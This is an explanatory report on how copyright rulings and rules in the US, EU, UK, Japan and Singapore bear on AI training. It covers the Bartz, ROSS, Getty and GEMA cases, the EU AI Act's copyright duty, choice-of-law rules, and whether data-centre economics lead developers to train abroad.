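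In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The company had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning the ones Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, which had trained its Llama models on the plaintiffs' books. But Cooper and colleagues report that he thought training on protected works would generally be illegal, and that Meta won because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". He thought they should have argued that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones. Alsup had dismissed this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching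 schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival works.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training, and it ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each containing a question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took thousands of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that copyright protected the 2,243 headnotes at issue and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

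Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains the court's reasoning. ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote, because the headnotes only helped to train the system. The judges looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same, which made the use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had taken well under 1 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court thought even that was too much, since ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, though less easily. ROSS also competed directly with Westlaw. Its advertisements compared the two, and some law firms had switched.

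ROSS's system generated no text of its own, and the court stressed that it was not generative AI. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that its product doesn't replace any particular novel. That argument is weaker for a model that people consult instead of reading the newspaper it was trained on, or for an image generator that people use instead of hiring the illustrators whose pictures were copied to train it. The ruling binds federal courts in only a few places, chiefly Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, while copyright owners have filed most of their suits against the large developers in California and New York.

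No appeals court had ruled on generative models by early November 2026, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) describes the law as unsettled. Apart from the dispute over flooded markets, judges disagree about whether losing the fee for a training licence counts as harm to the owner. The trial judge in the ROSS case counted that loss, but Alsup and Chhabria did not. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that AI training is not automatically fair use. Google argued in a June 2026 policy paper that training on public web pages should stay protected and that copyright law should look at what models produce (PYMNTS, *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*, 2026).

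### What losing costs, and the price in Bartz

Losing a copyright case in the United States can be very expensive. An owner who registered a work in time can claim a fixed sum for it without proving any loss: from $750 to $30,000 a work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that copies without permission can estimate its expected damages as

chance of losing × number of works × damages per work

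If a developer copies 500,000 registered books and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing a copyright suit, its expected damages are $37.5 million at $750 a book and $7.5 billion at $150,000 a book. The estimate depends mostly on the sum a jury would choose, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

Anthropic faced this problem after Alsup's ruling, which left the claims about piracy for trial. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The deal covers more than 482,000 books, at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). For that many books, the law allows damages from about $360 million to about $72 billion. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright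 lawsuit* (2026), which calls the deal the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. Anthropic downloaded seven million copies, but the deal covers far fewer books because many files were duplicates and many owners had not registered their copyrights in time.

The $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay was for taking the books from pirate sites, not for training on them, which Alsup had found lawful. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future models. Buying and scanning all 482,000 books at, say, $20 each would have cost less than $10 million. Moving to Singapore would not have saved Anthropic the $1.5 billion, because the exception there doesn't cover known pirate sources. Japan's exception has no such limit, though the government has advised developers to stay away from pirate sites.

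Legal uncertainty harms even a developer that would win in court. ROSS shut down its service in 2021, blaming the expense of the lawsuit. The appeal ruling came five years later, so even a win would have been too late to save the company. Anthropic, by contrast, announced $13 billion of new funding in September 2025, the same week as its settlement. Cooper and colleagues conclude that unclear law keeps new companies out and favours those with large legal teams. A clear statute like Singapore's is therefore worth most to small developers, which can't afford to wait for a ruling.

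### Copyright next to the other costs of a model

The UK government puts worldwide sales of AI training datasets at £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1 percent of that year's £197 billion of investment in AI. It infers that data is not the largest cost of making a model, and names research staff, hardware and energy as the main costs.

The 1 percent figure would badly understate the bill if developers had to license everything, because it counts only what they paid for, and they paid nothing for most of the works they copied. It is also a poor measure of data's share of any one model's cost, because the £197 billion includes money for companies that train no large models.

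No one knows what full licensing would cost, but rough sums give a sense of the range. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 115 million books of ordinary length. At $3,000 a book, they would cost about $350 billion, well above total world investment in AI in 2024. Nobody would pay that, and most web pages are worth far less than a book. At the low end, if a hundred large owners each charged what Google reportedly pays Reddit, the bill would be $6 billion a year. Even that is close to the $7 billion or so that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. Developers would drop works whose owners asked too much, so the true figure also depends on how well models can learn from less data.

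Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) broke down the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Their breakdown has no line for data. They found that the total cost of the most expensive models was growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so newer models cost far more, and each component's share may have changed.

| Cost | Share of the total | Does it differ much between countries? |
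|---|---|---|
| Research staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% | Yes, but staff need not move with the computers |
| AI chips | 23–32% | Not in price, though some countries can't freely buy them |
| Other server parts | 15–22% | Little |
| Networking between servers | 9–13% | Little |
| Electricity | 2–6% | Yes, several times over |

Only costs that vary by location count in the inequality. Chips make up a large part of the bill, but they cost about the same in Osaka as in Ohio, so they cancel out. Copyright could therefore affect the choice of site even if it came to only a few percent of the total, and electricity is also only a few percent. So the usual argument that copyright is too cheap to matter fails. A better argument that it matters little is that developers can't get enough power and chips in most places at any price.

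### Why data centres are where they are

In March 2025 the largest known AI cluster was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimate that it had 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. Running all year, it would use about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours, so it would cost an extra $260 million a year to run in a country where power costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour. The extra cost would equal Anthropic's settlement in under six years.

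Getting power is a bigger problem than its price. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while new transmission lines in rich countries take four to eight. If the hardware in Colossus loses its value over four years, waiting a year for a grid connection after buying the chips would waste about $1.75 billion. Developers therefore look for sites with spare grid capacity or supply their own power. In Memphis, xAI brought in gas turbines to generate power on site.

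Singapore, which has perhaps the clearest copyright exception for developers, is among the hardest places to find power. It stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, when they were using about 7 percent of its electricity, and has rationed capacity since. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and Singapore's hot, humid climate raises the cost of removing it. Cold air and cheap hydropower have drawn data centres to Norway and Sweden. Japan has more room than Singapore but imports most of its fuel.

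Governments also influence where chips can go. The best AI chips are mostly American designs, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced ones to China, changing the limits several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports to most other countries. Of the three countries that Sag named as destinations for American AI, Japan was exempt, but Singapore and Israel would have needed Washington's approval to receive chips in large numbers. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect. An American developer that leaves because of American copyright law may therefore still need the American government's cooperation.

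Investment tends to go where power and chips are available. A site on this scale needs billions of dollars in advance, and the companies that can spend that much, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, already have land, staff and electricity contracts in the United States. A country with enough capital of its own can overcome this advantage. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of energy and money, and in 2025 it agreed with American companies to build one of the world's largest AI campuses in Abu Dhabi. The project depends on American permission for the chips.

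Data centres, by contrast, don't have to be near researchers. Engineers in California can run a job in Tennessee, and a delay of a few hundredths of a second doesn't affect training. A data centre does need electricians and technicians on site, but these are a small part of the staff.

As a result, computing power is heavily concentrated. Pilz and colleagues found about 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 percent in China. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. For data centres of all kinds, the International Energy Agency put the American share of electricity use in 2024 at 45 percent, China's at 25 percent and Europe's at 15 percent. The UK government knows of no frontier model being trained in a British data centre. American copyright law can't be the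 main reason for the American lead in data centres, because the law has been uncertain throughout the building boom, and cheap power, capital and chips explain the lead well enough.

### Which steps move easily

The data and the finished model are easy to move. Fifteen trillion tokens of plain text take up about 60 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could carry across the Pacific in about 13 hours. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes, and the same connection could carry them back in 11 minutes. Raw crawls and video are much larger, but developers can send disks by air.

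Computation is easy to move on a small scale. A start-up that wants to finetune an existing model can rent a few hundred chips in Tokyo for a week. But a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections between them, and cloud companies build such clusters to order, under contracts that last years. A frontier developer can therefore realistically change countries only when it chooses its next site, much as a steel company reconsiders its location when an old mill wears out.

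The power supply, the building and the permits don't move at all.

### Collecting in one country and training in another

Collecting training data takes only a few servers and a good connection, but it causes much of the legal trouble. In *Bartz*, Anthropic won on training but lost on how it had acquired books. A developer may therefore be tempted to keep its chips in Texas and move only its crawlers and storage abroad. Whether that reduces its legal risk depends on which country's law applies to each copy.

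| Where the works are collected | Where the model is trained | What the developer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan | Japanese law for both steps |
| United States | Japan | American law for the downloads, Japanese law for the training; American law may reach the training too |
| Japan | United States | Japanese law for the downloads; fair use for the dataset's arrival in America and for the training |

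The second arrangement is probably the worst way to use a lenient country, because it leaves the downloads exposed to American law and, under the Second Circuit's 1988 approach, perhaps the copying in Japan too.

The third arrangement keeps the first downloads outside American law, but sending the dataset to Texas makes a new copy there. The developer would have to persuade a judge that this copy was fair use. It could point out that it had made the original lawfully in Japan, and the copyright owner would answer that the works came from a pirate site. No American court has ruled on such a case.

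A developer could try leaving the dataset in Tokyo and streaming it to the American chips a little at a time. *Position* cites a 1993 Ninth Circuit ruling that loading software into a computer's working memory makes a copy, and on that basis training copies the works wherever the chips are. In 2008 the Second Circuit held, more narrowly, that video passing through a buffer for about a second did not count as a copy. Training also goes through text quickly, so a developer could argue that the same reasoning applies, but it would be risking a cluster worth billions on that argument.

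Moving also doesn't remove liability for past copying. According to *Position*, an infringement is complete when the copying happens, and deleting the file or filtering the model's answers later doesn't undo it. A company that built its dataset in California and then moved to Tokyo could still be sued in California over the dataset. If it took the dataset along and kept training on it, it would be using the copies in dispute.

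Having someone else collect the data may not help either. ROSS's contractor and a subcontractor did the copying from Westlaw, and on appeal ROSS didn't dispute that it was responsible for what they did. The court therefore didn't have to decide the point, so a developer that buys a finished dataset from an independent foreign supplier has a better case. But the developer still has to check what the dataset contains. LAION, for example, publishes links to pictures, not the pictures themselves, so anyone who trains on its collection has to download each picture again and is responsible for that copy.

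Some claims don't depend on copyright. Websites' terms of use often forbid automated collection, and *Position* points out that an owner can sue for breach of contract even where a copyright exception covers the copying. Copyright is territorial, but a company that accepted a website's terms from an office in San Francisco is still bound by them if it puts its server in Osaka.

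## Rules that follow a model into the country where it is sold

A developer that trains in Osaka will usually still want customers in Paris and London. France and Britain can't easily police a server in Osaka, but they can set conditions on what companies sell in their own territory. A *market-access rule* is a condition of this kind that applies wherever the product was made. The EU's carbon charge on imported steel is an example. If a strict country had an effective market-access rule for copyright, a developer would save nothing by training elsewhere, at least on the models it sold in that country.

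The EU has come closest to regulating models by where they are sold, through a duty in its AI Act. Copyright owners have also tried to use older laws against models from abroad, including British law on importing infringing copies and German copyright law as it applies to a chatbot's output.

### The copyright policy that the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates text, pictures or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. The largest Llama 3 model took nearly 400 times that many. The duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Offering the model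 to Europeans over the internet from a foreign server counts as placing it on the market.

Under Article 53(1)(c), the provider must have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights", and in particular must identify and respect the opt-outs that copyright owners make under Article 4 of the 2019 Directive. Developers who give their weights away must do this too, although the Act exempts them from some other documentation requirements.

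Only the Commission can enforce these duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Its enforcement powers began a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model, order the provider to fix a breach, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, the limit would be $600 million, less than half of what Anthropic paid to settle *Bartz*. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, and the Commission doesn't expect them to retrain those models where that is impossible.

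The Commission checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and follows it. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, it does not check the training data work by work. This process does not compensate an author whose book the developer used against her wishes.

Independent experts wrote a code of practice for the Commission, published in July 2025, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its copyright chapter commit to obey robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may fetch from a website. They also promise not to bypass paywalls, to avoid notorious pirate sites, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to take complaints from copyright owners. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among about two dozen early signatories.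 Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. None of the big Chinese developers was on the first list. Companies that don't sign must still follow the Act and show in some other way that they do.

### Whether the duty carries EU copyright law abroad

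Suppose an American company crawls a French newspaper from a server in Virginia, ignores the newspaper's opt-out, trains a model in Texas and sells it in France. Lawyers disagree about whether it has broken any European rule.

Several scholars, including Alexander Peukert and Eleonora Rosati, read Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act as a "market entry requirement", under which models sold in the EU must have respected EU copyright law wherever they were trained. Michiel Poesen sets out their case in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*. These scholars argue that a duty to have a compliance policy would be meaningless if the provider did not also have to comply. The EU's privacy law and its Digital Services Act already reach foreign companies in this way. The best textual support is recital 106, which applies the duty regardless of where the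 copying took place, so that no provider can gain an advantage in Europe through lower copyright standards.

Poesen is not convinced, because he thinks a duty to put a policy in place does not change the territorial reach of copyright law. João Pedro Quintais's *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) examines whether the Act improperly reaches beyond Europe's borders, and Poesen reports that Quintais shares his conclusion. A recital can help to interpret an EU law but can't add a rule to it. On the narrow reading, the American company can truthfully say that it complies with EU copyright law, because it copied nothing in the EU.

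Both readings have an awkward consequence. If the narrow one is right, the clause requires almost nothing of the American companies legislators must have had in mind, since they train their models mostly in the United States. If the broad one is right, the EU changed a basic principle of copyright in 27 countries through a clause about company policies, without amending the copyright statutes.

An intermediate reading avoids some of this trouble. Article 53(1)(c) names opt-outs specifically, so the Act could create a separate duty to respect them, owed to the Commission rather than the copyright owners. The French newspaper would then have no copyright claim over the copying in Virginia, but the Commission could still fine the company or keep its model off the market. For a developer choosing where to train, this would matter nearly as much as a change in copyright law, if the Commission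 was willing to use these powers, which it has had for only four months.

The dispute matters less in practice for companies that signed the copyright chapter, since they have promised to obey robots.txt for the models they sell in Europe. Publishers and developers have also been moving towards a single worldwide signal. According to Patrick Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt instruction against AI training. A developer that obeys such an instruction everywhere gives up some of the advantage of training in a permissive country.

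### Importing the weights into Britain

British law has an old rule against importing infringing copies, which legislators wrote with things like pirate records in mind. A record pressed abroad counts as an infringing copy if pressing it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Anyone who imports it for business, or sells it, is liable if they knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy. Lawyers call this *secondary infringement*. It helps copyright owners because it applies even if the copying was legal in the country where it took place.

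Getty Images relied on this rule against Stability AI because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. People in Britain could download the weights of Stable Diffusion, and Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because training the model in Britain would have meant copying Getty's photographs there without permission. If the court had agreed, every model trained abroad on unlicensed works would have been at risk as soon as somebody downloaded it for business in Britain.

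Judge Joanna Smith ruled on the claim in November 2025. She accepted that an "article" under the import rule can be an electronic file as well as a physical object, so downloading a model may be importing it. But Getty lost because she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and the model's weights had never contained Getty's pictures, although training on those pictures had changed the weights. Getty won only a narrow point on trade marks, because early versions of the model sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark.

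In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Even if Getty wins, a developer that keeps the weights on a server in Oregon and lets British customers use the model through a website has arguably not imported anything, so the import rule would not reach it. A ruling for Getty would mostly hurt companies that publish their weights and the British businesses that download them, while OpenAI and Anthropic could keep offering their closed models much as before.

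### The song lyrics in Munich

A week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court found against OpenAI in a case that did not depend on where the company had trained its models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. When GEMA's staff gave ChatGPT simple prompts, it produced the lyrics largely as written.

The court held OpenAI responsible both for the lyrics stored in the weights, which made the model itself a copy, and for the model's answers. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for the answers they requested. The judges disagreed because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model. OpenAI appealed.

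The Munich and London courts had different facts before them, so their rulings conflict less than they appear to. Getty did not show that any of its pictures were in Stable Diffusion's weights, while GEMA could show the judges the lyrics in the model's output. Given the same evidence as the Munich court, a British court might well find that a model was an infringing copy, and the import rule would then apply.

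An owner can sue in Germany over a chatbot's answers without knowing where the developer trained the model, because the answers reach users there. German courts can order the company to stop and fine it up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. Because the place of training doesn't matter, such cases do little to keep training in strict countries or bring it back. OpenAI would have faced the same claim over its chatbot's answers if it had trained in Berlin, and a developer can often reduce the risk by removing duplicates from its data and blocking answers that match known texts. These suits also help only owners whose works come out recognisably, and a model may learn from millions of books that nobody can get it to reproduce.

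### The opinion in *Like Company v Google*

The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on generative AI. Its first case on the subject comes from Hungary, where Like Company, a publisher of news websites, sued Google. Like Company says Google used its articles to train Gemini models and that Gemini reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024. Inbar Preiss (2026) reports in *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* that the judges asked at the hearing whether Google's training abroad escaped copyright rules. Google's lawyers said the chatbot doesn't store or reproduce protected articles.

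On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court, proposed how it should decide. The judges don't have to follow such an opinion but usually do, according to AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026), which reports that the judgment is expected in about six months.

Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he thought training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. He discussed training anyway, in case the Court disagreed, and concluded that the exception for text and data mining (TDM) generally permits developers to train on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante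 el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

Cornelißen describes the conditions on that permission. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or break through technical barriers, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar counts robots.txt as a valid opt-out and thinks even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. His view favors copyright owners more than the Hamburg court's decision in the photographer's suit against LAION.

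In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) also considers whether EU law can protect copyright owners against training outside the EU. He regards this part of the opinion as hypothetical, and he warns that on such matters he sometimes gives only a provisional view. If the judges follow his advice and don't answer the training questions, their judgment won't settle the argument between Peukert and Poesen. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious for a related reason, that the facts of the case are unclear and the consequences could be far-reaching.

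Gemini fetches news pages when a user asks about current events and writes its answer from them. Szpunar advises that this can infringe the publisher's right if Gemini accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may still report the facts. Google would be responsible if such copying was inherent in its business model or if it had not taken credible and effective steps against it. As in Munich, it would not matter where the model was trained.

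If the Court eventually adopts his view of training, a developer will gain less by leaving the EU. It could lawfully train in Europe on any work that it had lawful access to and whose owner hadn't opted out. If it moved to Japan and sold in Europe, it might have to respect the same opt-outs under the AI Act. Moving would then spare it only the remaining legal doubts and the risk that European owners would sue over the copying itself.

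### Changing which country's law applies

Poesen thinks none of this deals with the main problem, which is how courts choose the applicable law. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, a judge applies the copyright law of the country for which the owner claims protection, and that law covers only copying done in that country. Poesen calls it forum shopping when a developer puts its servers in a lenient country, and he reviews the alternatives that scholars have proposed.

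Suppose a German photographer keeps her pictures on a server in Ireland. A company based in California copies them and trains a model on machines in Japan, then sells the model in France.

| Rule for choosing the law | Law that would apply to the training | How someone could exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where the copying took place (the present rule) | Japanese | The developer moves its servers |
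| Where the copied work was stored, which Peukert calls *lex scraping* | Irish | The owner moves her pictures to a server in a stricter country |
| Where the developer is resident | American | The developer moves its residence |
| Where the effects are felt | French, and perhaps German | The developer stops selling there |

If the developer's residence decided which law governs training, a developer could change that law while leaving its chips in Texas, somewhat as companies can choose their corporate law. Changing its registration would not be enough, though, because Rome II treats a company as resident where it has its central administration.

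Poesen prefers a rule based on effects, or one that lets the judge weigh together the developer's residence and place of business, where it acted, and where it caused damage. Scholars drafted a model rule of the second kind in the 2011 CLIP Principles on intellectual property disputes. Either rule would make it much harder to escape strict law by moving servers.

Developers sell the same model in nearly every country. If the law of each country where a model has effects applied to its training, a developer would need to satisfy dozens of copyright laws for the same act, and in practice the strictest law would govern everyone who wanted to sell there. A judge who weighs several factors could avoid that, but developers and copyright owners would have little idea in advance which law the judge would pick. The European Parliament's call to adapt territoriality didn't change Rome II, the EU regulation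 that determines which country's law applies to infringement claims.

### Britain's Option 1

A government can also write the market-access rule into its copyright law. In its consultation on AI and copyright, the UK government offered four options. Under Option 1, developers would need a licence for all text and data mining, and models could be imported into the UK only if their development had complied with British copyright law. Option 3, which ministers first preferred, was a copyright exception for text and data mining that rights holders could opt out of, much like the EU's. By March 2026 ministers no longer had a preferred option.

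The case for an import condition comes from the government's own assessment of Option 3, which concludes that an opt-out under British law is unlikely to have much legal effect if developers keep training in other countries. No frontier training is known to take place in Britain, so a law that covered only training done there would bind hardly any of the companies that copyright owners are worried about.

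The case against such rules is that some developers might delay their leading models in Britain or withdraw altogether. The assessment warns that this would happen if licences cost a lot compared with what a developer can earn in the UK. British companies would then adopt AI more slowly. A quarter of them were using some form of it in January 2026, up from 16 percent a year earlier. The assessment quotes an estimate by the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, that adopting AI could raise British output in 2030 by £55 billion to £140 billion. That estimate is highly uncertain and covers all AI, so losing a few leading models would remove only part of the gain. The creative industries would also suffer, since they use AI themselves.

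The warning makes sense because a developer's cost of complying, unlike a steel mill's, doesn't depend on how much it sells in a country. A mill that sells a fifth of its steel in the EU pays the carbon charge on that fifth. A developer trains one model for the whole world, and the whole model has to comply with British law if it is sold in Britain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that licensing everything would cost a developer $1 billion a year and that it earns $300 million a year in profit from British customers. It would leave, or it would train a weaker model for Britain alone. If the EU adopted the same condition and the developer earned $2 billion a year in profit there, it would pay for the licences and sell in both places. A rule that drives developers out of one medium-sized country might therefore work if several large markets adopted it together, because the developer would pay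 for compliance only once.

### Who has actually left

Developers have often threatened to leave the EU, or withheld products from it, since the argument over AI rules began. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and two years later OpenAI signed the code of practice.

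Several companies have delayed products in the EU or withheld them. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple held back its AI features for European iPhones from 2024 until the spring of 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules for large platforms. From 2024, Meta's licences barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using the Llama models that can read images, though people there could still use other firms' products built on them. Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment after a privacy dispute about training on Facebook and Instagram posts. The Chinese company Tencent released models under licences that exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea.

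None of these companies gave copyright as its main reason. The clearest withdrawal over copyright is older and did not involve AI training. In 2014 Spain passed a law requiring news aggregators to pay publishers a fee that the publishers couldn't waive. Google closed Google News in Spain that December and reopened it only in 2022, after Spain had changed the law to let publishers negotiate for themselves.

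The European record suggests that developers will delay a product for months while they sort out their legal risks, but that very few will permanently give up a market of 450 million people. Google News was easier to abandon than a main product would be, because Google made little money from it directly.

The European experience doesn't show that the British warning is unfounded. The AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy and respect opt-outs, but it does not make them pay for anything they can do without. Option 1 would make them license every protected work they mine, in a market with about a seventh of the EU's population. Spain in 2014 is probably the closer comparison, since the government there also required payment for something Google could get free elsewhere, and the market was too small to make paying worthwhile.

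### Why a model is harder to inspect than a ship

Unless a model recites a work, as ChatGPT recited the lyrics, nobody can tell from its weights whether the developer respected an opt-out two years earlier. The Commission therefore depends on what developers write down, including the summary of training content that they must publish, and on whatever records it can demand. By contrast, port inspectors can see whether a fire door shuts, and customs officials can at least use the type of furnace to estimate the carbon emitted in making a tonne of steel.

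Ports can also impose penalties more easily, because the owner of a detained ship bears most of the loss. Taking a widely used model off the market would hurt thousands of European businesses that had built products on it as well as its provider, so the Commission would probably try fines first.

Like port control, the AI Act has little effect on anyone who doesn't need access. Fines mean little to a foreign developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download and has no European office, staff or bank account. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU, as Tencent does in its licences, a European company that builds the model into a product and sells it takes on the provider's duties. The Commission can easily fine that company, but the company had no part in the training and usually can't find out which works the developer copied.

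## Where AI training has gone so far

Nobody has documented a developer moving the training of a leading model abroad to escape copyright law. Rättzén found no case in 2024, and most of the evidence since then is indirect, consisting of counts of models by country, statistical comparisons of countries with different rules, and surveys that ask companies what they might do. Very little of it measures where training takes place. A country can gain AI companies, offices and investment without hosting any large training runs, as Britain has.

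### Britain has developers but no frontier training

Britain had almost 6,000 AI firms in 2024, with 86,000 employees and £12 billion of output, more than double the year before, according to the UK government. It is the world's third-largest destination for AI investment. The government knows of no frontier training in British data centres, though people in Britain design frontier models, and it values development work of this kind at about £2 billion a year. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but has trained its frontier models abroad. Designing a model involves little copying of protected works compared with the first long round of training on web text.

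British companies also make a smaller share of important models than they used to. Epoch AI keeps a database of "notable" models that advanced the state of the art or were widely cited or used. Companies based in Britain made about 11 percent of them in 2010–14, about 3 percent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The government thinks copyright is probably one barrier, but says computing capacity and energy costs may also have driven the decline.

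British copyright law didn't get stricter in those years, so a change in the law can't explain the fall. The law loosened slightly in 2014, when Parliament added the exception for non-commercial research, as DLA Piper notes. But the same law may have started to hinder developers more. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, began with systems that played games, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, and a program that learns by playing games needs few copyrighted works. Once the leading models were learning from trillions of words of web text, the ban on unlicensed commercial copying became an obstacle.

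But other parts of making a model got much harder at the same time. In 2014 an Oxford University team trained VGG, one of the best-known image models of its day, in two to three weeks on four graphics cards. xAI's cluster in Memphis has 200,000 chips. A country without the power or capital for such clusters would have dropped out of the count under any copyright law. The EU's record is consistent with this. Its members had to allow commercial data mining, subject to opt-outs, from 2021, yet Stanford University's AI Index counted three notable models from all of Europe in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China.

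Ownership also explains part of the fall in Britain's share. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2025 Google DeepMind released several Gemini models. Britain's share for that year can be zero only if the count credits those models to the United States.

Copyright may still be enough by itself to keep frontier training out of Britain. The government says the evidence suggests that the present law effectively prohibits training foundation models there. *Permission to Learn*, a paper from the think tank Onward, blames copyright for major developers, including British ones, training abroad. But Onward also complains about British power costs and planning rules. If each of these obstacles is enough to stop a developer, removing only one will not bring training to Britain.

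Smaller companies could move more easily. *UK AI Sector Spotlight 2025* (2025), from the start-up network Tech Nation, surveyed a select group of 100 leaders of British AI companies and found that about a third were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The UK government reports that more than 25 percent cited better funding or a larger market, and more than 10 percent cited regulation. ITPro's *UK's AI sector booms* attributes the problem to a lack of capital and talent. If the 10 percent refers to the third who might leave, only about four people cited regulation, which also covers privacy and much else. A start-up that moved its headquarters abroad but kept training in London would still face the same copyright rules.

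### Japan, Singapore and Israel after they loosened their rules

If lenient copyright law drew training, some of it should have gone to the three countries Sag named as likely destinations. Japan first let companies copy works for data analysis under a 2009 law and widened the rule in 2018. Singapore's exception took effect in November 2021, and Israel's Ministry of Justice published its opinion in December 2022.

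The AI Index counted 61 notable models from American organisations in 2023 and 15 from Chinese ones. Israel had four, the same as Britain, and Singapore had three. Japan wasn't in the top ten. Four is a lot for a country of Israel's size, but its AI industry is older than the ministry's opinion. AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, released its first large language model in August 2021. The count is based on where a developer is located, which may not be where it trains its models.

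Computing capacity is a closer measure of where training happens. Pilz and colleagues found that three quarters of the AI supercomputing capacity in their data was in the United States, and they describe the roles of Japan, Germany and Britain as marginal. Those three countries have very different copyright laws.

Japan and Singapore have mostly gained offices, cloud investment and work on adapting models. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024 and released a version of GPT-4 tuned for Japanese. The same month, Microsoft said it would spend $2.9 billion over two years on cloud and AI infrastructure in Japan. Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and recent versions start from models that Google, Meta or Alibaba trained. Finetuning also involves copying works, so a lenient law may help with it, but finetuning needs a tiny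 fraction of the computing power of a frontier training run.

Larger training runs did move to Southeast Asia, but for access to chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres there because the centres offered the advanced Nvidia chips that American export rules kept out of China. Much of the region's capacity is in Singapore and Malaysia. Leading developers will evidently train abroad if they gain enough by it. Malaysia's copyright law gave them no obvious reason to go there. Douzenis's *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation* puts Malaysia among the countries whose rules on AI training are uncertain or restrictive.

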